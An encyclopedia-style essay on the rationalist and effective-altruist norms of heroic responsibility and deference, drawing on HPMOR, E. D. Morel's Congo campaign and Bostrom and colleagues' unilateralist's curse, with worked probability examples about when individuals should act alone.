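# Heroic responsibility and deference norms in rationalist and effective-altruist culture

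## What the two norms ask of people

Rationalists and effective altruists teach one another the norms of heroic responsibility and deference. Someone who takes heroic responsibility for an outcome holds herself responsible until she has achieved it, whatever her role and whoever is officially in charge. Under a deference norm, a person gives weight to other people's judgement, or waits for it, before believing something or acting. The two norms are usually compatible, but they conflict over drastic acts, meaning acts that have large effects on others and are hard to reverse. People who think AI could kill everyone have more occasion than most to wonder whether they should take one.

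The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a discussion site that the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members study how human reasoning goes wrong and try to reason better. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff argue that machines much more intelligent than people would probably wipe humanity out. Effective altruism is a movement of about the same age, with its oldest institutions in Oxford. Its members use evidence and argument to work out how to help others most, then give money or choose careers accordingly. Some pay for malaria nets, some campaign against factory farming, and many work on AI risk, where the two communities overlap most. Effective-altruist donors have funded much of the research on AI safety, and many of the researchers read and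 write on both communities' forums.

### Harry's speech to Hermione

The phrase "heroic responsibility" comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. His Harry, the adopted son of a professor, brings the experimental method to Hogwarts, the school of magic. Partway through the book, his friend Hermione Granger decides to stop the bullying there. In *Chapter 71*, she and seven other girls creep through the corridors, listening for bullies to fight and victims to rescue.

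In chapter 75 Harry and Hermione argue about what she owes the girls who might get hurt. Hermione thinks a responsible student tells Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and that the problem is then McGonagall's. Harry replies that this is how someone playing the role of a responsible girl would behave. He argues instead for heroic responsibility, which means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". In his view, if the girls got hurt, Hermione would still be at fault even if she had told a teacher, followed the school rules and tried her best, and even if someone else was in charge. Her job is over only when the other girls are safe for good.

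LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* page keeps the core of this idea, defining the term as a responsibility to get the job done no matter what, which includes never passing that responsibility to others. The idea is older than the phrase, and the page links to essays Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, such as "Trying to Try" and "Shut up and do the impossible!".

A later scene in the book makes clearer what Harry means by "fault." After a troll gets into the school and Hermione dies, McGonagall tells Harry that the professors are responsible for students' safety and he is not. Harry replies that blaming a part of the system that won't change is as pointless as stepping off a cliff and blaming gravity, and that the only actions he can change by blaming anyone are his own. He adds that if he did blame her, it would be for ordering everyone to stay in one place or face expulsion, which kept older students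 from flying out with him to search for Hermione when he begged for help. For Harry, then, fault is mostly a way of deciding where to look for the next thing to do. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* quote a reader, writing in a discussion thread Yudkowsky had endorsed, who similarly says that responsibility refers to what you are willing to do about a thing, not to anything in the thing itself. The podcaster, who has tried to live up to the code, thinks only gods could.

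The speaker is still a fictional eleven-year-old, and Yudkowsky warns readers in a disclaimer at the front of the book that Harry is not always wise. People who like the speech also disagree about what it commits them to.

People disagree about how many problems heroic responsibility covers. Under johnswentworth's *Heroic Responsibility* (2025), a LessWrong post that explains the idea through a business owner, a commenter wrote that the world contains countless problems nobody is going to solve, and that it seemed absurd for all of them to be his job. Others answered that you choose a problem and then take responsibility for every part of it, including the parts that fall to other people's departments. Several commenters also thought the business owner was a poor example, since everyone already expects an owner to answer for the business. They preferred cases like E. D. Morel, a clerk at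 a shipping company in the 1890s. Morel noticed that his employer's ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. He worked out that armed men were taking the rubber by force and set out to expose them, though none of this was part of his job.

Effective altruists have also taken up the speech. In *Taking ethics seriously, and enjoying the process*, a talk to organisers of university groups, kuhanj read out Harry's words and argued that the world would be much better if effective altruists felt more heroic responsibility. The task was to correct the course of society at large, which is nobody's job and which nobody is paid to do. kuhanj also complained that the movement worries too much about its mistakes and too little about what it fails to do. One reader replied that they did not want to encourage heroic responsibility, even though they often take on the mindset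 themselves. Another wrote that the movement had deliberately moved away from it towards a milder message. One talk and a few forum comments are decent evidence that people still disagree about this, but poor evidence of how many take each side.

### Four habits that go by the name of deference

Deference has no founding scene, and people use the word for at least four different habits.

**Adjusting your beliefs.** Epistemic deference means moving your beliefs towards those of people who know more. For example, a man who is sure that the mole on his arm is harmless becomes less sure when two dermatologists say they would like to remove it. He has deferred to them epistemically even though he has not yet done anything about the mole. The strong form of epistemic deference is called "modesty". A modest person gives her own opinion no more weight than she would give the same opinion from anyone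 else who was equally well informed.

**Waiting for agreement.** Three sisters inherit a house. One is certain that they should sell it this spring and holds the papers that would let her do it, but she waits until the other two agree. She may keep her opinion of the housing market and think they are being foolish the whole time, because she has given up only acting alone.

The deference norm asks people to keep to their role. For example, a junior accountant who finds an invoice that looks wrong reports it to his manager and goes back to his ledgers. The manager, and perhaps the auditors, then decide what to do. Hermione had something like this in mind when she proposed to tell McGonagall.

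**Obeying common moral rules.** A woman finds a wallet containing £300. She knows of a charity that would do more good with the money than the owner is likely to, but she hands the wallet in with the cash still inside. She has deferred to a rule that most people share over her own estimate of the consequences.

A person can have any one of these habits without the others, though they are easy to confuse because cautious people often have all of them. The sister with the papers waits for agreement without changing her mind. The man with the mole could show good epistemic deference by listening carefully to the dermatologists, and still make the terrible decision to cut it off himself. An accountant who goes over his manager's head to the auditors has stepped outside the chain of command without lying or stealing.

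The EA Forum has an entry on the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it alone. It lists several remedies, some of which restrict the individual more than others. Members of a group can talk to one another before acting, which leaves each of them free to go ahead afterwards. They can set up a procedure and decide as a group, which removes that freedom. Or they can adopt a norm of deferring to the other members' beliefs or actions. Someone who says "you should have consulted people" might mean any of these, and a person who sincerely talked to six colleagues and then ignored their views has followed only the first.

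### Owning an outcome and authorising an act

Heroic responsibility and deference mostly concern different questions, though they look like opposites. Heroic responsibility is about who is accountable for an outcome, while deference, at least where it concerns action, is about who may decide whether to take an action.

A woman wants a safe crossing on her street after a car hits a child. She owns the outcome in Harry's sense if she counts the traffic herself, attends every council meeting, finds out which official is delaying the file, and keeps pressing after the council sends a polite letter. She does not paint the crossing herself, because that decision belongs to the council. She can fully accept the council's authority and still consider the child's safety her responsibility. The engineer who signs the plans, by contrast, authorises the crossing but may never think again about whether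 children get across safely.

The comments under johnswentworth's post include an office example. A junior employee in the legal department, say an intern, notices a problem that each department keeps passing to the next. He goes to the department heads and tells them they need to settle who will deal with it. If they are too proud to take an intern's advice, he gets them to think it was their own idea, or threatens to take the problem to the chief executive. He takes on far more than his job requires, while the people with the authority to make each decision still make it.

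Epistemic deference fits with ownership even more easily. A person who needs the girls in the corridor to be safe has every reason to check whether she has misread the situation, and the easiest way is to ask someone who knows more. Keeping to a role is harder to reconcile with ownership. Heroic responsibility by definition extends beyond a person's role, so it will cause friction even when nothing drastic is happening. Another commenter under the same post warned that many business owners dislike employees taking responsibility for things the owners want to control, and that some will stop the work outright.

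Harry does not distinguish being responsible for an outcome from being allowed to break rules to achieve it, and his speech supports two readings. When he says that following the school rules is no excuse, he may mean that Hermione can keep every rule and still have failed if she doesn't protect the girls. On that reading she should look for a better plan, which can be perfectly permissible. Or he may mean that she should break the rules if they stand in the way, which gives her permission as well as responsibility. His talk of doing whatever it takes leans towards the second reading. But at least one commenter on the 2025 post rejected it, saying that people are wrong to treat heroic responsibility as a justification for breaking moral rules. In this commenter's view, someone who takes it on has to see the job through inside those rules and notice when the right call is to give up. Readers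 can't settle the question from the text, and much of the later argument depends on which reading a person absorbed.

### Where they collide

The distinction between owning and authorising reconciles the two norms only as long as some permitted act will solve the problem. It stops helping when the act that seems necessary is drastic and the people around you object to it or don't know you are considering it.

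Suppose a researcher at an AI company becomes convinced that the model her team is about to release would help amateurs make biological weapons. She tells her manager, who takes her concern to the safety team. The team looks at her evidence and concludes that the risk is small. The release will go ahead in a week. She could send the internal test results to a newspaper.

By Harry's standard, telling her manager did not end her responsibility. If people die, she will have failed, even though she raised her concern through the proper channels. But all four kinds of deference count against the leak. Competent colleagues have seen the same evidence and read it differently, which ought to make her less confident. They have not agreed to the leak, and she probably hasn't asked them, because she can guess their answer and asking would reveal the plan. Deciding what the company publishes is not a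 researcher's job. She also promised to keep the company's documents confidential.

She has a reply to each of these. She can say that her colleagues own shares in the company and a group that profits from the release will never agree to stop it, that the chain of command had its chance, and that saving thousands of lives surely justifies breaking a promise of confidentiality. Any of these replies might be correct, but a researcher who had misread the test results would think of them just as easily. She is also not the only person who could leak. If forty employees can open the same file, the newspaper gets the results as soon as the most alarmed of them decides to send them, whatever the other thirty-nine think. Once the results are out, nobody can take them back, including whatever they reveal about making weapons.

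A strong sense of ownership can put a person on either side of such a dispute. Alek, a blogger who admires Harry's speech, thinks that some kinds of responsibility can be extremely dangerous. His possible example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who might be trying to build powerful AI because he feels responsible for curing cancer. Alek is only guessing at Altman's motives, but the example shows that people racing to build a technology and people desperate to stop it could both be acting on the same norm.

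People defend four positions on how to live with both norms. Those who put heroic responsibility first hold that vital work goes undone because everyone leaves it to someone else, so a person who sees the need should take responsibility for the outcome without waiting for permission. Those who put consultation first hold that nobody should take a drastic step on private judgement alone, and that someone whose well-informed peers disagree with her should usually go along with them. Others take a more modest view of responsibility, in which each person answers for doing her own role well and can trust other people with theirs. They argue that nobody can carry the whole outcome and that those who try often harm themselves or the work. Still others would keep the large aims but pursue them within fixed rules, such as no fraud and no violence, which a person follows even when she calculates that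 breaking them would be better.

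## The case for heroic responsibility

LessWrong writers used the phrase "heroic responsibility" for more than a decade before anyone explained it properly to outsiders. In November 2025, johnswentworth was surprised to find that none of the about forty posts listed on LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* page introduced the idea to newcomers. His own post uses a car dealership as an example, which makes the argument sound less grand than Harry's speech and its steps easier to check.

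A dealership sells a car with a faulty part. The customer calls the sales department, which passes him to legal, which passes him to the garage. The garage can't find a replacement and sends him back to legal. Helping him is nobody's job in particular, so it becomes the owner's job, because the owner loses the money if nobody does it. The owner can delegate the work, but somebody has to notice that nobody is assigned to it and assign someone.

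Next the owner hires Bob to run the adverts, and some days Bob doesn't send any out. This is more demanding for the owner than the faulty part was, because the task is now someone else's job. The owner can truthfully say "I hired Bob for that", but the adverts still haven't gone out. So the owner has to get Bob to do the job or find someone who will, whether or not that is fair. In the last version, an outside agency handles the adverts, and its departments pass the problem around. The owner has no authority there but still has to work out whom to call and how to persuade them.

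Defenders of heroic responsibility argue that tasks fall between roles and that the people who hold those roles often fail in predictable ways. A woman who must be at her sister's wedding, and who knows that the railway cancels the 5.40 train one day in three, takes an earlier one. She may also complain to the railway, but she doesn't treat the complaint as enough. Defenders want her to plan around a slow official or a distracted manager in the same way. How often bystanders and institutions fail is a separate question, which psychologists have studied in experiments and Yudkowsky discusses in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017).

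Yudkowsky returned to the speech in August 2012, when he linked LessWrong readers to a Reddit discussion of it and told them to read the replies rather than the opening post. A commenter under his link wrote that people use the word "responsible" both to judge one another, as when a committee decides who did his share, and to decide what to do next. Someone who confuses the two will choose what earns approval when she meant to choose what gets the result. Telling Professor McGonagall protects Hermione from blame, but whether it keeps the other girls safe depends on what McGonagall does. The commenter thought Harry partly makes the same mistake, because he keeps judging his own conduct, and by a standard under which any failure makes him bad.

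### Caring about strangers

A car dealer has a reason to chase the ad agency because he cares about his takings. The argument so far applies only to people who already care about a result, and most people don't care about distant strangers in that way. In *On caring*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tries to give them a reason to care.

Soares writes about scope insensitivity, the way human feelings fail to grow with the size of a problem. Saving one life feels wonderful, and saving a billion would feel about the same. He describes an internal "care-o-meter" that suits a circle of roughly 150 people and can't register more. He then imagines Daniel, a student whom a fundraiser stops in the street after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Daniel pictures himself on the beach with one oiled bird. He would happily spend three minutes washing it, or pay $3 for someone else to. Thousands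 of birds need washing, so he multiplies, and finds to his horror that his concern for them is worth at least two months' hard work or $50,000. Then he thinks of factory farming, hunger, war and the future of humanity.

Daniel can't give the $50,000, because the same multiplication makes other problems look even more urgent. He used to ignore the birds because they weren't his problem, but now everything is his problem, and he leaves the birds alone only because so much else comes first. Soares says he isn't trying to make anyone feel guilty and would rather people joined the effort proudly.

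The multiplication assumes that the ten-thousandth bird matters as much as the first. Many people will grant that about birds on a beach or children with malaria. Soares also applies it to the quadrillions of people who might live in the future, where it is easier to resist. A reader who admired the essay replied in *on on caring* that they prefer a thriving society of 10,000 people to a dysfunctional one of a million. Someone with that preference can still accept everything Soares says about people who are already alive and suffering.

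kuhanj's talk to organisers of effective-altruist student groups takes the argument to its largest scale. It surveys the direction of the world and finds much of it bad. Farmers and fishers kill over 70 billion land animals a year and more than a trillion aquatic ones. On the estimate he uses, between 300 and 1,000 people work on AI for each person who works on making it safe. He doubts that slightly more money for good charities, or a few dozen extra trainees in AI safety, will change trends of that size.

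He thinks that effective altruists take the amount people are willing to give as fixed and focus on spending it well. They ask for 10% of a person's income because the figure is familiar from religious tithing and doesn't frighten anyone. They seldom ask what would make people want to give 90%. He cites *Strangers Drowning*, Larissa MacFarquhar's book of profiles of extreme altruists, as evidence that people's sense of duty can expand. MacFarquhar writes that in wartime people come to expect sacrifices for strangers that would look fanatical in peacetime, and their behaviour changes to match. The altruists she profiles live as though it were always wartime. If she is right, how much responsibility people take depends partly on what those around them treat as normal, and people in a community that praises caution will take less.

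kuhanj makes this complaint about effective altruism since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, misused billions of dollars of customers' money. Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's largest donors. kuhanj calls the conduct of the people behind FTX extremely unethical, unilateral and reckless, but says they had an ambition and urgency that the movement's main organisations now badly lack. He doesn't know how much of the present timidity came from the collapse, but he thinks effective altruists gave up something valuable along with the recklessness. He wants the boldness back with firm limits, including non-violence.

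When a reader objected that the ideal has a poor track record, kuhanj replied that his view depends on how well things will go if people carry on as usual, and on whether it is easier to do good than to cause harm. He is pessimistic about the first. He is fairly hopeful about the second, because things that seem good to common sense usually are good, and clever schemes that strike ordinary people as wrong, such as fraud or violence, usually are wrong. His optimism therefore covers giving away more money, taking a harder job for less pay and speaking up in public, but not taking drastic action because of an argument that one's friends find alarming.

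### What following up is worth

The dealership argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a teaching assistant finds a fire door that won't open, and the expected harm if nobody deals with it is 10 units (the numbers here are invented). She reports the door to the site manager, and such reports get a door fixed 60% of the time.

If she reports the door and does nothing more, it stays stuck 40% of the time, so the expected harm is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Suppose instead she checks, finds the door still stuck and tells the head teacher. Checking and escalating uses up 0.5 in her time and the site manager's goodwill, and it works half the time. Once the first report has failed, the expected loss is therefore 0.5 + (0.5 × 10) = 5.5. The report fails only 40% of the time, so the overall expected loss is 0.4 × 5.5 = 2.2.

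| What she does | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Reports and stops | 4 |
| Reports, checks and escalates if needed | 2.2 |

Reporting does most of the good, though Harry disparages it. Following up then removes nearly half of the remaining harm, with little downside. Escalating has a downside of 0.5, so it is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 5% chance of preventing a harm of 10. The example slightly favors escalation by counting that downside only when the report has failed, since she has to check to find out whether it has. Counting the full 0.5 every time would bring the total to 0.5 + (0.4 × 5) = 2.5, still well below the 4 for reporting alone.

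This calculation does not support going round the site manager and taking the door off with a crowbar. To justify that, she would also need to estimate the chance that she has misunderstood the door, the damage if she has, and the chance that someone else was about to fix it properly. The sum favours persistence because following up wastes only half a point if she is wrong about the door, while a drastic act would do more harm.

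One LessWrong commenter, who had given up on the novel around chapter 53, would have given Harry much the same advice: tell McGonagall, monitor the situation, and escalate if nothing improves. A reader who learns only this from the speech has still learned a lot, because most people who report a problem never check on it afterward.

### The shipping clerk

Historians confirm the main points of the story LessWrong commenters tell about E. D. Morel, but his discovery took years longer and he had more help than the commenters imply.

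Morel joined the Liverpool shipping line Elder Dempster in 1891, at eighteen, on £70 a year. He taught himself the geography, economics and history of West Africa and rose to head the company's Congo division, according to Vanderstraeten (2015) in *Morel (Edmund Deville)*, an entry in a Belgian biographical dictionary. He also wrote for newspapers at night, and for years his articles served the interests of Liverpool's shipowners. At the time, King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State. His officials demanded quotas of rubber and ivory from the Congolese, and his colonial army punished shortfalls with violence and death, as Snider (2015) explains in *Morel, Edmund Dene*.

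Because Morel spoke French, the company sent him to Belgium to deal with officials and watch the ships load. The Brussels Times' *The men who exposed the horrors of Leopold’s Congo* describes him on the docks at Antwerp, watching guns go out and rubber and ivory come back. He concluded that "nothing was going in to pay for what was coming out," but he was slow to reach that view. The Aborigines' Protection Society, a British campaign group, had been complaining about the Congo since 1893, but as late as 1897 Morel published an article sympathetic to the Belgians there. According to Vanderstraeten, he changed his mind after comparing the colony's exports with its budgets. If nobody was paying the people who gathered the rubber, forced labour was the only explanation left.

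Then Morel told his superiors. They had a lucrative contract to protect, and they offered him a handsome raise, according to LitCharts' study guide to *King Leopold's Ghost*, Adam Hochschild's history of the Congo. In the second half of 1900, while still working for Elder Dempster, he published six unsigned articles on "The Congo Scandal". He left in 1901 and founded his own newspaper in 1903. That year the British government sent its consul, Roger Casement, into the interior, and Casement's report confirmed the accusations. Casement didn't think diplomacy would be enough, and he inspired Morel to found the Congo Reform Association, as *Roger Casement and the Congo* (2009) records. Leopold gave up the colony in 1908, which Snider attributes partly to the association's work.

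Readers who like Harry's speech can fairly cite Morel as an example. The Congo trade was his department, but nobody had asked him to find out how Leopold obtained the rubber, and a raise would have satisfied most people. He also went further than the teaching assistant with her fire door, since writing against a client while on the payroll breaches an employer's trust. Even so, little of what he did required others to take his word. He published figures and testimony that other people could check. Casement checked them first, and then a commission that Leopold himself appointed did so and confirmed the abuses in 1905. Governments made the decisions. Morel's admirers chose him because he succeeded, so his story doesn't show how often such campaigns go well.

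Morel was also careless at times. Vanderstraeten accepts that the atrocities were real and that Morel relied on sound witnesses, but finds that he came to generalise wildly and to dismiss favourable evidence without examining it. Although Morel never claimed that officials cut off hands as a punishment for missing a rubber quota, he let his campaign dwell on severed hands until the public believed that they did.

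### Which problems become yours

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and one of LessWrong's longest-standing contributors, objected to johnswentworth's summary of heroic responsibility, in which a problem becomes your job if nobody else is actually going to solve it. He found it absurd that every unsolved problem should be his job. He also asked what the idea added. If it meant picking the problem on which an hour of your time does the most good, effective altruists already gave that advice, and he couldn't see what was heroic about it.

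The reply he got was that people choose what to take responsibility for. The dealer has taken responsibility for his own business, not for the bakery next door. This also addresses Wei Dai's second question. Effective altruists' advice helps a person pick a problem, while heroic responsibility governs how she acts afterwards, for example when the problem involves four departments and she has no authority in any of them.

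That answer is sensible, but Harry's speech doesn't contain it, and the difference can matter a great deal. One commenter described a friend who made credible threats of suicide and told him it would be his fault if her life fell apart. He said the idea of heroic responsibility had been "immensely toxic" to him there. He got out only by deciding that he did not bear the final responsibility, and staying hadn't been helping her either. Someone asked whether responsibility still counts as heroic when another person pushes it onto you. Someone else pointed out that by Harry's wording it plainly does, since he allows no excuses and a friend's manipulation would be one. Another commenter suggested starting from what you care about, because the norm is about how to put everything into getting something you want, and you are allowed to want your own life too.

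A commenter also suggested separating what you believe about blame from how you act, and cited the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among people who produce a result together. You take every order in which they could have joined in, work out what each person adds on arrival, and average the results. If any one of three lifeguards could save a drowning swimmer alone, the first to arrive adds the whole rescue and the other two add nothing. Each comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. By this measure, a lifeguard is wrong to think that the rescue depends entirely on her. She may still do well to act as though it does, because otherwise all three might wait for one another.

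If all three reason like this, all three jump in and nobody is watching the rest of the beach. A commenter who likes the norm warned rationalists about this, saying they tend to try to take responsibility for everything, in an anguished and exhausting way, or to act as if nobody else could be taking it. The commenter said they would do better to find out who else is working on the problem and what those people are likely to do.

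Letting people choose their problems makes the norm bearable but also weaker. One defender of this choice said that if you decline to take on a problem, it may never get solved, but you haven't failed in any responsibility. kuhanj wants a stronger norm, because he objects to comfortable people looking at factory farming or AI risk and declining. Soares comes closer to satisfying him with Daniel, who regards every problem as his and works on the worst ones first, so he can leave the birds on the beach without pretending that they are somebody else's business. But Daniel reaches this view by discovering how much he already cares. Soares gives no reason to wash the birds to someone who does the multiplication and still doesn't care about them.

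### Villains have it too

*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025), published on LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer Dumbledore's Army five days after johnswentworth's post, argues that people can take heroic responsibility for bad goals as well as good ones. A James Bond villain who builds a criminal empire inside a volcano has an audacious goal, ignores society's disapproval and waits for nobody's permission. Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden both took heroic responsibility, though King could have decided that he was one minister with one church, and bin Laden that leading a global jihad wasn't his job. Two people can also take it for directly opposing goals, as when one campaigner devotes herself to getting homes built and her neighbour will do whatever it takes to block them. The post advises asking whether the goal is right before cheering on the person pursuing it.

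One commenter replied that criminals have to show initiative because nobody will steal for them, whereas most people who want something good done expect someone else to do it. If so, villains already have this quality and decent people have too little of it. That would be a reason to teach it to decent people, though it assumes that a teacher can tell who they are. In the 2012 discussion under Yudkowsky's link, a commenter had argued that destroying things is easier than helping people, so if everyone took heroic responsibility for their own values, a handful of people with bad ones might ruin things for everybody else. Someone replied by asking what could replace individual judgement, since even deciding to follow a code means judging that the code is best. That is true, but a person who has judged in advance that they shouldn't trust themselves in certain situations will behave very differently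 in them from someone who decides afresh each time.

Another reader of the post said he judged people by how hard they try to do what is right, so he counted heroic responsibility as a sign of moral strength even when the results are bad. He added that people are also to blame if they don't take care to find out whether they are right. A commenter had made the same demand more strongly in 2012, saying that anyone who takes on heroic responsibility must put heroic effort into working out what a hero ought to do.

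Morel's later life shows why that effort matters. In 1920, angry about the Treaty of Versailles, he published *The Horror on the Rhine*, a pamphlet accusing African soldiers in France's army of occupation of assaulting German women and girls. He had again taken up a cause nobody had assigned him, with the same energy and gift for publicity, but this time he didn't try to verify the stories. Snider describes how the pamphlet played on racist fears of Africans, the people Morel had spent a decade defending.

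## The case for consulting and conforming before drastic acts

Morel published *The Horror on the Rhine* without checking his stories. More care is not a full safeguard, because even careful, well-meaning people are subject to the unilateralist's curse when each of them is free to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how the curse works and is the main argument for consulting others before a drastic act.

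In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

They also give real cases. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did. He imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He resolved to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He set off Britain's bomb project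 by telling his colleagues, and later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues are fairly sure that Austin was wrong to import the rabbits, but they don't claim to know whether Rotblat was wrong to speak.

### Why the most optimistic person decides

Their model has *N* people, any of whom can launch a project. Each wants to launch it only if it would do more good than harm. The project has a true value, *V\**, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate is *V\** plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low and is independent of the others' errors. Anyone whose estimate is above zero launches the project.

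Take a harmful project with a true value of −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person favours this project by mistake only if she overestimates it by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. More generally, if *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, the chance that one person makes this mistake is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**). The chance that at least one of *N* people makes it is

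*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*

For the project worth −1, the formula gives these results:

| People who could launch it | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The project is equally bad and the people are equally sensible in every row. The group acts too often because the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. Adding people to a group usually makes its average guess more accurate, but it also usually pushes the highest guess further above the truth.

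Good projects don't have this problem. If the project were worth +1 and five people could launch it, it would not happen only if all five badly underestimated its value, which would occur about one time in 10,000.

The problem reverses when any one person can block a project. In a Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, so he stays there. Bostrom and colleagues give the modern example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some vetoes, but even five members who wanted only the common good would block too much, because the most pessimistic of them would decide.

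### Ten judges

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives a simpler version of the problem. Ten organisations campaign for AI systems that might have morally important mental states. Each has to judge whether to make the subject a national political issue now or wait until the science is further along, and each is right 90% of the time in hard cases like this. If acting now would do harm, the chance that all ten see this is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

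The ten could agree to require more support before anyone acts. The table shows how often they would make each kind of mistake, assuming their errors are independent and they are equally accurate about good and harmful projects.

| Judges who must favour the project | Harmful projects launched | Good projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | Almost none |
| Any two | 26% | Almost none |
| Six | 0.015% | 0.16% |
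| Eight | Almost none | 7% |
| All ten | Almost none | 65% |

A rule that lets anyone veto is as lopsided as one that lets anyone act. If a group that has suffered from one rash member starts requiring everyone's agreement, it would lose 65% of its good projects. Requiring six votes nearly eliminates both harmful launches and missed opportunities, because six people who are each right 90% of the time are seldom all wrong at once. If a harmful launch would be far worse than a missed opportunity, the group might sensibly require seven or eight.

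Some people who say they have consulted have done what the row for two judges describes. An enthusiast asks her nine colleagues one after another and goes ahead as soon as one agrees with her. This is better than acting alone, but the ten will still launch about a quarter of the harmful projects they consider. She would learn more by deciding beforehand whom to ask and how much agreement she needs.

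Better judgement also helps, though less than voting does. If criticism from inside and outside each organisation cut its error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance that all ten would leave a harmful project alone would rise from 35% to 74%. People may also agree more easily to seek criticism, because nobody has to give up the freedom to act.

### How to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. Someone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough that a group whose members all followed the principle would launch neither too many projects nor too few. The principle also applies to blocking projects, so a lone objector should sometimes let one proceed. People who follow it can still sometimes act alone and disagree with the group. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways of following it, which require quite different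 things of a person.

People can share what they know and try to reach agreement, but this takes time, and they may not know who else is in a position to act. A scientist who fears that her discovery would help terrorists can't send it to everyone in her field to ask whether she should publish it. Even people who have seen the same evidence often disagree.

Alternatively, each person can correct her own estimate without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder knows that if she wins the auction, everyone else valued the item less, so she bids below her own estimate. Someone thinking of launching a project can likewise ask what the project is probably worth if she turns out to be its most optimistic judge. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier working paper, write this as

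*P*(*V\** | win) = *P*(win | *V\**) *P*(*V\**) / *P*(win)

where "win" means that hers is the deciding judgement. The left-hand side is how likely each possible value of the project is, given that everyone else has declined to launch it. In their worked case, projects are worth zero on average and vary as widely as people's errors do. A person who alone could act should launch anything she estimates at above zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this in practice, since the value of a real project is rarely a single number.

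*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* extends this reasoning with game theory that economists developed to study juries. If you are one of the ten judges and you like the project, your decision matters only if none of the others will launch it. In that case, if the others simply follow their own judgement, all nine must think the project harmful. If good and harmful projects were equally common beforehand, the odds are about 43 million to one that you are mistaken, so you hold back.

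But the others can work this out too. If they would all hold back whatever they thought, you learn nothing from their inaction, and you may as well trust your own judgement and launch. The reasoning is consistent only if each judge who likes a project launches it some of the time. If there are ten judges and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each should do so about 26% of the time. Harmful projects then go ahead 23% of the time instead of 65%, and the group loses 7% of the good ones. That is a big improvement for people who haven't communicated, but a vote would do far better.

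Experiments suggest that most people don't make enough of this correction. *It Only Takes One* (Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Everyone who could make an event happen had the same goal but different information. Participants often acted when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more, and so they usually acted too often. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes held back from things that looked worth doing. When few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, this reluctance reduced the excess action. Someone who has absorbed Harry's speech might feel less reluctance, since he would consider himself just as much at fault for doing nothing, but the experiments didn't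 test this.

People can also keep their own opinion and give up only the decision, like the sister in the earlier example who holds the papers to the house. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". They show that even a deliberately silly rule can help, such as letting only the tallest person decide. Height has nothing to do with good judgement, but the rule works because the most optimistic person no longer always decides. In the example of the ten judges, it would cut harmful launches from 65% to 10%, while blocking 10% of good projects.

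They suggest that real groups defer to existing laws and customs where these would solve the problem. Where none exist, someone can press for a majority vote and accept the result. Biologists in the United States did something similar in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on guidelines for restarting the work. If a vote is impossible, a person can ask herself how the others would vote and act accordingly. She will often overestimate her support, but even a poor guess should restrain people who know they are unusually optimistic.

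Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should get a vote. Polling only the people who could launch a project may bias the result in its favour, because those who thought it was a bad idea may never have learned how to do it. If three people could act and millions would live with the results, it seems wrong to count only the three. But a country that intends to go ahead whatever the outcome has a weak claim to a vote.

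### When the argument applies

The model assumes that the people who could act share the same aims, make errors independently, and can each make the thing happen alone. The curse is much worse when the act is irreversible. The researcher in the earlier example, who is thinking of leaking her AI company's test results, can use these conditions to work out how strongly the argument applies to her.

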